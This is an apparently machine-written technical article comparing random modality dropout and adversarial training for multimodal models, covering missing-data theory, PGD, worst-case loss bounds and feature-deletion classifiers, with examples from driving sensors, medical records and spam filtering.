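# Random modality dropout and adversarial training: how each protects a model against missing, corrupted and attacked inputs

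## Missing, corrupted and attacked inputs, and the two ways to train for them

Modality dropout and adversarial training are two ways to prepare a machine-learning model for missing, corrupted or attacked inputs. A modality is one kind of input, such as camera images, audio, text or a set of laboratory tests, and a multimodal model combines two or more modalities in one prediction. Modality dropout removes whole modalities at random from the training examples. Adversarial training alters each example with the most damaging small change that a search can find.

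A self-driving car may have a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR), which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. A neural network combines data from both to draw one set of boxes around nearby vehicles and people. The camera feed could stop because a cable fails, the image could be noisy, or someone could alter its pixels so that the network overlooks a truck. In all three cases the laser scan is intact, so the car might still be able to rely on it.

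A detector that combines a camera and a laser scanner often can't fall back on one when the other is missing. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested an established detector of this type, BEVFusion, on driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector's boxes match real objects. BEVFusion scored 0.669 with both sensors and 0.564 without the camera. Without the laser scanner it scored 0.011, which means it found almost nothing, although the camera images were perfect. The images contained usable information, since a differently built detector, UniBEV, reached 0.35 from the camera alone.

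A corrupted input can harm a model more than a missing one. BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score was 0.703 with clean sensors, 0.536 with no camera, and 0.345 in the heaviest of three grades of camera fog. If the fog affected only the camera, as its label suggests, the corrupted images did more harm than losing the camera entirely. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and Nguyen, 2026) found that moderate attacks on the camera were enough to cause severe errors in systems that also had radar.

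### Faults and fusion

A modality is missing when nothing usable arrives from it. The system can generally detect this and respond. For example, Essl and colleagues propose a detector that has a flag for each sensor and skips the combining step when only one sensor is present.

A corrupted modality still reaches the model, but with noise, blur, lost scan lines or a misaligned clock. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) calls such sensors "corrupted-but-present". The damage may be severe and may not be flagged, but nobody has optimised it against the model.

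An attacked modality also arrives, but someone has chosen the change to raise the model's error. Researchers usually study norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes whose size is at most a radius ε. Under the most common measure of size, the maximum norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines a single-source perturbation as the worst norm-bounded change to one modality while the others stay intact. The altered truck image is an example.

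Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy when every modality is present and unaltered. It is the baseline for measuring the effect of all three faults, and a defence may lower it.

How far a fault spreads depends partly on fusion, the step that combines the modalities. Early fusion joins them near the raw inputs. Late fusion first processes each one separately, and in its simplest form just averages the separate predictions. Many systems sit in between. Yang and colleagues write such a model as

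$$f(x) = h\big(g_1(x_1), \dots, g_M(x_M)\big)$$

where each $g_i$ extracts features from one of M modalities and $h$ combines them. A single network can also fuse at several depths. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, joined two kinds of hand video soon after feature extraction, because the signals were alike, and held back body pose and sound until a later shared layer.

### Modality dropout

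Modality dropout grew out of ordinary dropout, which sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Neverova and colleagues applied the idea to whole input channels in a method called ModDrop. They wanted to prevent false dependencies between channels and to get meaningful predictions from whatever channels remained at test time. They were building a recogniser for Italian conversational gestures, and an earlier version, trained without ModDrop, had placed first of 17 teams in a 2014 competition. One forerunner was 2011 work by Ngiam and colleagues, which *A Unified Representation Network for Segmentation with Missing Modalities* (Lau, Adler and Sjölund, 2019) also cites.

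Neverova and colleagues started from an ideal objective, the sum of the model's losses over every combination of modalities (each alone, each pair, each triple and so on). M modalities have 2^M − 1 combinations with at least one present, or 15 for four modalities. They drew one combination at random at each step instead of computing every term.

1. Take a training example x = (x₁, …, x_M) and its correct answer y.
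2. Draw a mask m = (m₁, …, m_M), in which 1 keeps a modality and 0 drops it. If every entry is 0, draw again.
3. Put a placeholder uᵢ wherever the mask has dropped a modality.
4. Compute the loss, the penalty for the gap between the model's prediction and y.
5. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then take the next example.

Modalities are dropped at random only during training. After that, the model receives complete inputs unchanged, and any modality that is actually missing is handled the same way as the dropped ones were.

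Ordinary dropout has no equivalent of the redraw in step 2, because a layer has so many units that they practically never all vanish at once. With only a few sensors, losing all of them is much more likely, as Liu, Siravuru and colleagues pointed out in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017). Their simulated racing car had three sensors, so dropping each with probability 1/2 would remove all three in one draw out of eight. They therefore drew directly from the seven patterns that keep at least one sensor, and noted that flipping a coin for each sensor and redrawing whenever all three are dropped has the same effect.

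Independent coin flips remain the plainest way to draw a mask. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), on engine diagnostics for heavy vehicles, drops each of three modalities with probability 0.2 and keeps at least one active. Lau and colleagues, who worked with four types of brain scan, first drew the number k of modalities to drop. They used a truncated geometric distribution, in which every further loss multiplies the probability by the same factor θ, up to a largest permitted number N:

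$$P(\text{drop } k) = \frac{\theta^k}{1 + \theta + \theta^2 + \dots + \theta^N}$$

The factor θ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller θ makes it rarer for many modalities to be dropped at once. They then chose which k modalities to drop, with every choice equally likely. For segmentation, which means outlining the tumour, they set θ to 0.5. The two schemes divide the training differently, as a calculation for four modalities shows.

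| Modalities dropped, of four | Coin flips, drop rate 0.2, empty mask redrawn | Truncated geometric, θ = 0.5, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 6.7% |

The geometric scheme yields more complete examples and, at these settings, over twice as many of the hardest examples, those with a single modality left. Suitable values of N and θ vary. Lau and colleagues had to keep at least two modalities in every example because their unified representation network compares the features of different scans during training.

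Other schemes suit other expected failures. Essl and colleagues, with only two sensors, trained on every example three times, with both sensors, with the laser only and with the camera only, so nothing was dropped at random. *TSMD* (2026), a paper on finding highlights in video, has a variant that leaves a quarter of the examples clean and removes exactly one complete stream from each of the rest. Another variant blanks scattered frames, which imitates brief gaps rather than a dead sensor.

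Researchers also disagree about rescaling. Ordinary dropout adjusts the size of the signal to compensate for the units it silences. Liu and colleagues kept a version of this, doubling the surviving sensors' values if those sensors supply half of all the features. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026) uses no rescaling, on the grounds that the model should be unaffected when a modality is really missing, and that the complete input is just one of the cases seen in training. In *LRMM*, Wang, Niepert and Li (2018) instead distinguish their method from ordinary dropout by where it is applied, since it removes modalities at the input layer rather than masking hidden units.

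### What stands in for a missing modality

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, write a missing modality as a null symbol, ⊥, and list three ways to implement it: a mask token, a stream of zeros or a learned vector. Neverova and colleagues used zeros, which remain common. But zeros can also represent real input. If a dark image is also all zeros, the model cannot tell a missing camera from a night scene. The zero placeholder amounts to the average input if the designer has shifted each input to an average of zero, as Neverova and colleagues did.

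*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) compares four ways of handling a missing modality in one network. The first fills in each feature's average over the training set, and the second inserts a vector that the network learns for each modality. The third deletes the modality's place in the sequence, so the network works on a shorter input. The fourth fills in the average and adds a binary indicator that the modality is missing. *ModDrop++* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which works on multiple sclerosis scans, makes further use of such an indicator. It adjusts the weights of the network's first layer with a code of ones and zeros that marks which scans are available. All such indicators require a person or a system to have detected that the input is missing.

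### Why the modality is missing

The coin in modality dropout is blind to the example. Real absences often have causes, and statisticians sort them by a classification that Donald Rubin published in 1976. Let $x_{obs}$ be the data that arrived and $x_{mis}$ the data that did not. In formulas adapted from *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, the three cases are:

- Missing completely at random: $P(m \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis}) = P(m)$. The absence is unrelated to the data.
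- Missing at random: $P(m \mid x_{obs}, x_{mis}) = P(m \mid x_{obs})$. The absence may depend on the data, but only on what is observed.
- Missing not at random: the absence depends on something unobserved, even after one has taken account of everything observed.

*ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) applies three categories of missing data to a car with a laser scanner and a camera. If the scanner fails haphazardly, its data are missing completely at random. If it fails in bad weather and the camera shows the weather, the data are missing at random. If it fails because of the temperature, which the camera doesn't record, the data are missing not at random.

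*What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses blood pressure to explain why the term "missing at random" misleads people. Doctors measure blood pressure less often in young, healthy patients, whose pressure also tends to be lower, so the missing values differ systematically from the recorded ones. They can still be "missing at random" if the missing and recorded values have similar distributions among patients of the same age and heart health. Body weight is a harder case because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and is then more likely to record the body mass index, so the value itself affects whether it is recorded. No test on the data alone can establish that values are missing at random, because the test would need the missing values.

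Ignoring why data are missing can distort how useful each input appears. Choi and colleagues simulated two random bits and a label that is 1 only when both bits are 1. They hid the second bit and the label in 80% of the examples where the first bit was 1, and in 20% of the others. With nothing hidden, the first bit alone predicts the label with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When the incomplete examples were discarded, the first bit's score fell to 0.66, while the second bit's rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

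When modality dropout chooses what to drop independently of the data, the dropped inputs are missing completely at random. Some designs imitate the pattern of real gaps more closely but still choose this way. *Sequential Modality Dropout* deals with product catalogues, where 34.3% to 48.3% of items lack text, depending on the category. Because real gaps come in blocks, it drops a modality from a shopper's whole sequence of items at once, but the random draw still ignores the category.

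### Adversarial training

An attacker chooses a perturbation deliberately rather than at random. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An inner search looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and an outer search looks for the parameters that keep even that loss low. The paper covers only images, but the same form also applies to several modalities.

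For the inner search they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the radius around the example. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for every pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss. It moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the harmful direction. If the total change to a pixel now exceeds ε, it cuts the change back to ε; this is the projection. Then it repeats:

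$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^t),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where S is the set of allowed changes, $\Pi_S$ is the projection onto it, L is the loss and θ now stands for the model's parameters. After the last repetition the trainer computes the loss on the perturbed example and updates θ to lower it, as in ordinary training. For the small colour photographs of the CIFAR10 collection, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Each update thus needs seven extra gradient computations, which is most of the method's cost.

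PGD only approximates the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better, though they granted that isolated worse points could exist. The outer step also lacks a guarantee. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, stepping against the gradient at an exact maximum lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and the maxima are approximate, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

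With several modalities, the trainer must also decide which ones the simulated attacker may change, and by how much. A radius defined for pixels can't be applied to words. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 8/256 of the pixel range for video frames in one task and 0.8 for audio on its own scale. For text they allowed one word to be replaced per sentence, which is not a ball around the input. Letting the attacker change every modality at once covers more attacks but makes the task harder. Yang and colleagues chose one modality at a time, arguing that sensors without a physical link seldom fail together. Their training loss adds the clean loss to the worst loss from attacking each modality alone. They trained only the fusion stage this way and left the feature extractors fixed, because adversarial training of an entire multimodal model takes a lot of computation and tends to reduce clean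 accuracy.

### The two objectives in one notation

Let P be the distribution of masks, u the placeholders and ⊙ multiplication modality by modality. Modality dropout then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot u),\, y\big)\Big]$$

and adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

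where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If the attacker may touch everything, S holds all δ with $\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon_i$ for every modality i. For a single-source attack on modality i, S also requires that $\delta_j = 0$ for every other modality j.

Both objectives average the loss over the training examples. Within each example, modality dropout averages over masks, while adversarial training takes the maximum over a ball around the input. A missingness pattern that turns up in 2% of the draws supplies about 2% of the terms in the average, so a model can handle it badly without raising its training loss much. In adversarial training, the worst point in the ball sets the loss for that example, however rarely it would occur by chance. But the ball covers only small changes. Replacing a bright image with zeros may move a pixel by 200 on the scale where Mądry and colleagues allowed 8.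 The ball is also harder to test, because a tester can try all 15 patterns of four modalities but not every point in the ball.

Random modality dropout prepares a model for missing modalities, while adversarial training prepares it for attacks within a radius ε, and neither guarantee implies the other. Neither training formula covers fog or sensor noise, which leave the modality in place but can change it by far more than ε. Whether either method helps against them has to be tested by experiment. A fair comparison has to measure the same model on complete inputs, on each pattern of missing modalities, on corrupted inputs, and under attack within a stated radius, because a gain on one of these may come with a loss on another.

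## What each training objective guarantees

If adversarial training drives its objective close to zero, no change within the radius ε can do the model much harm. Mądry and colleagues point out that this follows by definition, because the objective is the average loss under the worst allowed change to each example. The guarantee can be quantified for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. When the model picks a wrong class, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07, an attacker can cause errors on at most about 10% of examples.

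Modality dropout gives a similar but weaker guarantee for missing modalities, because its objective averages over masks instead of taking the worst one. Both guarantees assume the exact objective, computed over the whole population of inputs. Real training uses a finite sample, and adversarial training also relies on an imperfect search for the worst attack, so a trained model can fall short of these guarantees.

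### Deletion as a perturbation

Deleting modality i means replacing $x_i$ with the placeholder $u_i$. That is the same as adding the perturbation

$$\delta_i = u_i - x_i$$

so the adversarial guarantee covers a deletion only if $\|u_i - x_i\| \le \varepsilon_i$. In other words, the placeholder has to lie inside the ball around the example.

Replacing an image with a placeholder almost always changes it by more than the radius used in adversarial training. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. A placeholder of zeros changes a white pixel by 1, about 32 times the radius, and a mid-grey placeholder changes it by about 16 times the radius. Under the maximum norm, one such pixel is enough to put the change outside the guarantee, which therefore covers deletion only for images that are already nearly identical to the placeholder.

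Some placeholders are not possible inputs, so Sui and colleagues treat the null symbol as an addition to the ordinary input space. If the placeholder is a mask token or a learned vector, there may be no combination of pixel values that produces it. In that case, no radius measured in pixel values includes it.

Adversarial training would cover deletion if the radius ε were large enough to put the placeholder within reach of every image, but the images would then no longer help the model under attack. The attacker could turn every image into the same placeholder, so the model's accuracy under attack couldn't exceed its accuracy with the images missing.

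### From the average over masks to a single mask

Let $L_m$ be the model's average loss when mask m decides which modalities are present. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, write the objective of random removal as a weighted sum of these losses:

$$\bar{L} = \sum_m P(m)\, L_m$$

If the loss is never negative, no single term can exceed the sum, which gives a bound for each mask:

$$L_m \le \frac{\bar{L}}{P(m)}$$

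Suppose a model has four modalities and training drops each with probability 0.2. The mask that keeps only the first has probability 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064, so the loss under that mask can be as much as 156 times the average. This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because a model with zero loss under every other mask would reach it. Even an average loss of 0.002 allows a loss of 0.31 when only the first modality is present. By the ln 2 argument, that guarantees only an error rate of at most 45% on such inputs.

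The factor depends heavily on the distribution of masks. *Latent Space Guided Scenario Sampling for Multimodal Segmentation Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes a uniform draw over all masks as the conventional form of random modality dropout. With four modalities, this makes the factor 15 for every mask. No other distribution has a smaller factor for its rarest mask, since 15 probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/15. A uniform draw has a drawback for complete inputs, as the following calculation shows.

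| Modalities present, of four | Coin flips, drop rate 0.2, empty mask redrawn | Truncated geometric, θ = 0.5, N = 3 | Uniform over 15 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 39 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 | 156 | 60 | 15 |

Each entry is the largest possible ratio of the loss under one particular mask to the average loss. The ratios grow quickly with the number of modalities. With ten modalities and a drop rate of 0.2, the ratio for a mask that keeps only one modality is about 2.4 million, compared with 1,023 when masks are drawn uniformly.

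The average loss may also have no chance of approaching zero. With cross-entropy, the lowest loss that any model can reach under a mask equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the surviving inputs are known. *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* (2023) converts this uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If X is the input that remains and the label Y has K possible values, then

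$$\text{error} \ge \frac{H(Y \mid X) - \ln 2}{\ln K}$$

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y given X. For ten equally common classes and an input unrelated to the class, the formula gives an error of at least 70%. (Guessing would in fact be wrong 90% of the time, and for two classes the formula gives no bound at all.) Modality dropout can therefore reach a low loss only if the modalities are redundant, so that whatever survives usually suffices. Where they aren't, the bound still applies to the excess, meaning the gap between the model's loss and the best achievable loss. An excess of 0.002 on average can hide an excess 156 times as large under the rarest mask.

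Nguyen and colleagues show that a model trained to the exact optimum with random removal predicts as well from any remaining subset of inputs as a separate model built for that subset. At this optimum, the drop rates don't matter as long as every mask has some chance of occurring. The result requires masks that are independent of the inputs and the label, and placeholders outside the range of real data. Adversarial training would instead need a placeholder close to the data.

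Nguyen and colleagues recommend −1 as the placeholder for a number scaled between 0 and 1. They found that −1 could make training unstable for whole images, so for those they use a blank or average image, which real images seldom resemble. In a simulation with nine numerical inputs, up to three of them missing, their recommended placeholders generally gave predictions closer to the optimum than averages did.

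A model can have good average accuracy and still do poorly on patients with a rare pattern of missing inputs. *REMIND* (Wu, Shuai and Shen, 2026) used hospital records to predict 48-hour mortality from diagnosis codes, clinical notes and laboratory values, any of which a patient might lack. These gaps were already in the records and did not come from random removal, but an average can hide a weak pattern in either case. A standard transformer was right for 83.0% of all patients but for 67.8% of the small group with laboratory values only. Laboratory values may carry less information, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the method proposed in *REMIND* reached 76.4% on the same group. Wu and colleagues also found that as training went on, the parameter changes that would help rare patterns pointed further and further away from those that the whole dataset favoured.

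One remedy is to minimise the largest $L_m$ instead of the average, which removes the factor 1/P(m). In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, a standard method of this kind raised overall accuracy to 84.3% but lowered it to 64.8% for patients who had only laboratory values. A guarantee about the worst group's expected loss may not hold for new patients when that group is small.

### Removing evidence and reversing it

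With four modalities, dropout trains the model on at most 15 masked versions of each example. The objective doesn't constrain how the model responds to small changes around those versions. A toy model shows how much damage such changes can still do.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each of two modalities have 1,000 coordinates, all equal to 0.01y. The model adds up all 2,000 coordinates and predicts the sign of the total.

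| Input | First modality adds | Second modality adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10y | 10y | 20y |
| Second modality deleted | 10y | 0 | 10y |
| Each coordinate of the second changed by −0.03y | 10y | −20y | −10y |

The model still predicts correctly when either modality is deleted. If it converts its total to a probability in the usual way, its cross-entropy loss is below 0.00005 under every mask that keeps at least one modality, so the dropout objective is almost zero for any drop rates. Under the attack, the loss is about 10 and every prediction is wrong.

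An attacker can reverse a modality's evidence instead of only removing it, as deletion does. In a linear model, replacing a modality with zeros removes its contribution, which is 10 here. The worst attack moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 here. The prediction flips once ε exceeds 0.02. A change of 0.03 is three times the size of the coordinates, but it is still within the limit of 8/255 commonly used for images.

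A better model could not fully fix this, because at ε = 0.02 the attacker can make one modality look exactly as it would with the opposite label. The two modalities then disagree, and the data contain no evidence of which one the attacker changed. With a third modality, a majority vote would identify the changed one. But ordinary training does not reliably produce a model that follows the majority, since Yang and colleagues found that an attack on one modality could outweigh two intact ones in standard fusion networks.

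Dropout offers some protection against one kind of gradual change. *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) studies generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In its setup, an opponent multiplies each input by an independent random factor that averages 1 and lies between 0 and 1/(1 − q), where q is the drop rate. The opponent's most damaging choice is dropout itself, with the surviving inputs scaled up by 1/(1 − q). The dropout loss is therefore an upper limit on the average loss under any such noise.

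At a drop rate of 0.2, the factors range from 0 to 1.25, which could represent a sensor with drifting gain. The attack in the toy model multiplies the second modality by −2, far outside that range. The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the example, while an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the example. Random removal gives a guarantee against attacks only if the model votes over many masked copies of the input at test time, which ordinary modality dropout does not do.

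### How adversarial training can discard a backup

Adversarial training can fail in the opposite way, by leaving a model dependent on one modality. Suppose two modalities each supply one feature. The strong feature averages y, the weak one averages 0.1y, and an attacker can shift each by up to ε = 0.2. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best robust linear model in such a setting gives the weak feature zero weight.

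They use the hinge loss, which penalises a model when its margin, the score multiplied by the correct label, falls below 1. For a linear model the worst attack has a simple formula, so the objective becomes an ordinary minimisation:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

The ε term is the attacker's effect, and the λ term discourages large weights. A weight of w on the weak feature adds 0.1w to the average margin, but the attacker takes away 0.2w. The same weight on the strong feature adds w, and the attacker again takes away 0.2w. Using the weak feature therefore lowers the average margin under attack, so the best model ignores it, along with any other feature whose average is no larger than ε.

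If the strong feature then goes missing, the score is always zero and the model can only guess. The weak feature might have been an excellent backup, because "weak" refers only to the size of its average. Without noise, it would equal 0.1y and identify the label every time. Modality dropout would keep a positive weight on it, because in some training examples it would be the only feature left.

The theorem assumes a linear model, features that are independent of each other once the label is known, averages that are mirror images for the two labels, and an attacker who can change every feature at once by up to ε. Linearity turns out not to be essential. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a result about two equally common classes with Gaussian noise. The best robust classifier of any kind is then linear,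 with weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$$

where μ holds the averages, Σ is the covariance of the noise, and z is the point in the attacker's ball closest to μ, with distance measured relative to the noise. Here μ is (1, 0.1). If the noise is independent, z is (0.2, 0.1), and the weak feature again gets zero weight. The formula extends to whole modalities. If each has its own radius and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the others, a modality gets no weight whenever its entire vector of averages lies within its radius.

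This puts modalities at particular risk when their evidence is spread thinly across many coordinates. In an example from Dan and colleagues, every coordinate has the same small average, which is 0.06 when there are 10,000 coordinates. A classifier that uses all of them makes fewer than one error in a hundred million, but an attacker with ε = 0.06 reduces every classifier to guessing. The same attack has little effect if a single coordinate carries all the evidence, with an average of 6.

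Correlation between the noise in the strong and weak features can determine whether the weak one works as a backup. Suppose the noise is equally large in both features. With a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives weights in the ratio 0.75 to 0.3, so the weak feature still works as a backup. With a correlation of +0.5, the ratio is 0.65 to −0.1. The model then uses the weak feature to cancel noise in the strong one, and if the strong one is missing, the prediction is wrong more often than right. The same danger exists without adversarial training, because the best classifier without an attacker also gives the weak feature a negative weight in this case.

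The result also depends on what the attacker may do. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) considers a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. For two equally common classes with equal, independent noise, the best classifier without an attacker is also the best one under attack, so the weak feature keeps its weight. The weak feature can also keep a positive weight if the attacker may change only one of the two features. The attacker would usually do more harm through the strong feature, so a small weight on the weak one adds to the margin without increasing the harm the attacker can do. Training against single-source attacks is therefore less likely to discard a backup than training against attacks on everything at once.

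*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found a similar effect with real images when it trained linear classifiers to tell two handwritten digits apart. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the digit, while the robust classifier gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on ε.

### Exact objectives and trained models

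Balcan and colleagues show that the usual training procedure may not find the exact solution that the zero-weight theorem describes. The procedure alternates between computing the worst attack on the current model and refitting the model to the attacked data. Suppose the weak feature starts with a positive weight. The attack moves the feature's average from 0.1y to −0.1y, so refitting gives it a negative weight. The next attack moves the average to 0.3y, and refitting makes the weight positive again. With enough weak features and a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, the procedure never converges.

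Balcan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with one strong feature, correct 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features whose means were half of ε. Solving the exact objective gave 70% accuracy with and without an attack, the same as using the strong feature alone. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Its clean accuracy must have come from the weak features, so the model would probably have stayed accurate without the strong one, even though it failed to resist the attacks it was trained against.

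The failure is milder when the model changes only a little between attacks, as it does in standard adversarial training. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, Balcan and colleagues found that the two procedures were about equally accurate under attack when the model took one gradient step per round. One extra step per round lowered the alternating procedure's accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20.

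For neural networks, the trainer relies on an approximate search for attacks, such as PGD, so a low measured loss may only mean that the search missed a worse attack. Often the measured loss is not low either. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best accuracy under their strongest attacks was 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR10 photographs, so the low loss that the guarantee requires was not achieved for the photographs.

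Finite data weaken both guarantees. For the Gaussian classes, Dan and colleagues constructed a classifier whose error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. This excess also grows as the attack narrows the separation between the classes, so a stronger attack requires more training data. In modality dropout, the model sees few examples of rare masks. A mask with probability 0.0064 appears only about 64 times in one pass through 10,000 examples.

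A developer can detect this shortage by measuring $L_m$ on held-out data. For the rarest mask, this gives an estimate of the actual loss instead of only a bound of 156 times the average.

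## Theory of inputs removed at random or by an opponent

Modality dropout keeps the average loss over masks low, but the loss under one mask can still be many times higher. Older theoretical work studies training that minimises the loss under the worst mask for each input, as if an opponent had chosen which part to remove. Most of this work deals with linear models and individual features, such as one pixel or the count of one word, but several results extend to whole modalities.

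### Deleting the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had in mind sensors that die and spammers who stop using telltale words. Their opponent knows the model and sets K features of each example to zero, possibly different ones each time. The classifier is linear and the loss is the hinge loss. Feature j contributes

$$c_j = y\,w_j x_j$$

to the margin, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and $w_j$ is the feature's weight. The worst-case loss is then

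$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_j c_j + s\Big)$$

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions. An image of 784 pixels has more than 10^79 different sets of 50 pixels, but the opponent doesn't have to try them all. The margin is a sum, so sorting the contributions is enough.

Here is a case with five features and K = 2:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Margin | Loss |
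|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete input | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| After the worst deletion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the two features were removed at random instead, only three of the ten possible pairs would cause any loss, and the average loss would be 0.15. A model with the same total margin, but with each feature contributing 0.42, would keep a margin of 1.26 whichever two features were removed, so its loss would stay at zero.

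Training has to find weights that minimise a loss with a maximum inside it. Globerson and Roweis replace the inner maximum with an equivalent minimum:

$$s = \min_z \Big[ Kz + \sum_j \max(0,\, c_j - z) \Big]$$

The number z acts as a threshold. In the example, z = 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, which is the sum of the two largest contributions, and no other threshold gives less. Both steps are now minimisations, so a solver can solve them together as a quadratic program, a standard problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, which in 2006 limited the method to roughly a thousand of each.

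In a linear model, a modality's contribution is the sum of its coordinates' contributions, so the opponent deletes the K modalities with the largest sums. Deep networks have no such shortcut, so a trainer has to search for the most damaging modality by computing losses.

Globerson and Roweis also considered an opponent who must delete the same features from every example, which is closer to a broken sensor. That problem is harder when there are many features, because a solver may have to check every possible set of deleted features. With four modalities and one deletion, there are only four sets to check.

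Their digit experiments used 12 pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, that an ordinary support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss) confused more than 5% of the time. They trained on 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. The robust classifier's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. However, they deleted the test pixels at random, so they didn't test the classifier against the opponent it was trained to resist. The best K in training was also smaller than the number of pixels missing from the test images. With 50 pixels missing, K = 25 worked best for telling 4 from 7.

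If the opponent deletes the 50 most useful pixels from an image of an eight, the eight looks much like a five. A deleted pixel has the same value as blank background, so deletion adds evidence for the wrong digit as well as removing evidence for the right one. Using zeros as a placeholder for a whole modality can have the same effect if zeros are also a possible input.

The spam experiments used 50 training emails. On a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, the robust classifier made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when no features were missing, perhaps because the latter had overfitted. On 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, the robust classifier did better with up to 20 of the 185 terms deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers approached an error of 40%, the same as labelling every email legitimate.

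### Why dense weights survive deletion

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, kept this kind of opponent but changed the penalty on the weights. With the usual penalty on squared weights, a model can put most of its weight on the most informative features. A penalty on absolute weights goes further and sets many weights to zero. Both penalties leave the model vulnerable to an opponent who deletes only a few features. Dekel and Shamir instead capped every weight at the same size C, so the model could reach a large margin only by using many features.

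They also give each feature a value, and the opponent may delete any set whose total value is at most N. The journal version, *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009), states the conditions for each training example as

$$y\Big(b + \sum_{j \in J} w_j x_j\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{V(J)}{P} - \xi, \qquad |w_j| \le C$$

for every set J of features that the opponent could leave. V(J) is the total value of those features, P is the least value that can survive, b is a constant, and ξ is the example's loss, which training minimises. The required margin is 1 after the worst deletion and rises when more features survive.

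These conditions are all linear, but there are too many. With 57 features of equal value and six deletions, each example has about 36 million conditions. Dekel and Shamir derived a much smaller linear program, whose size grows only with the number of examples times the number of features. It gives the exact solution if every feature has a value of 0 or 1, and otherwise an approximation with a bounded error.

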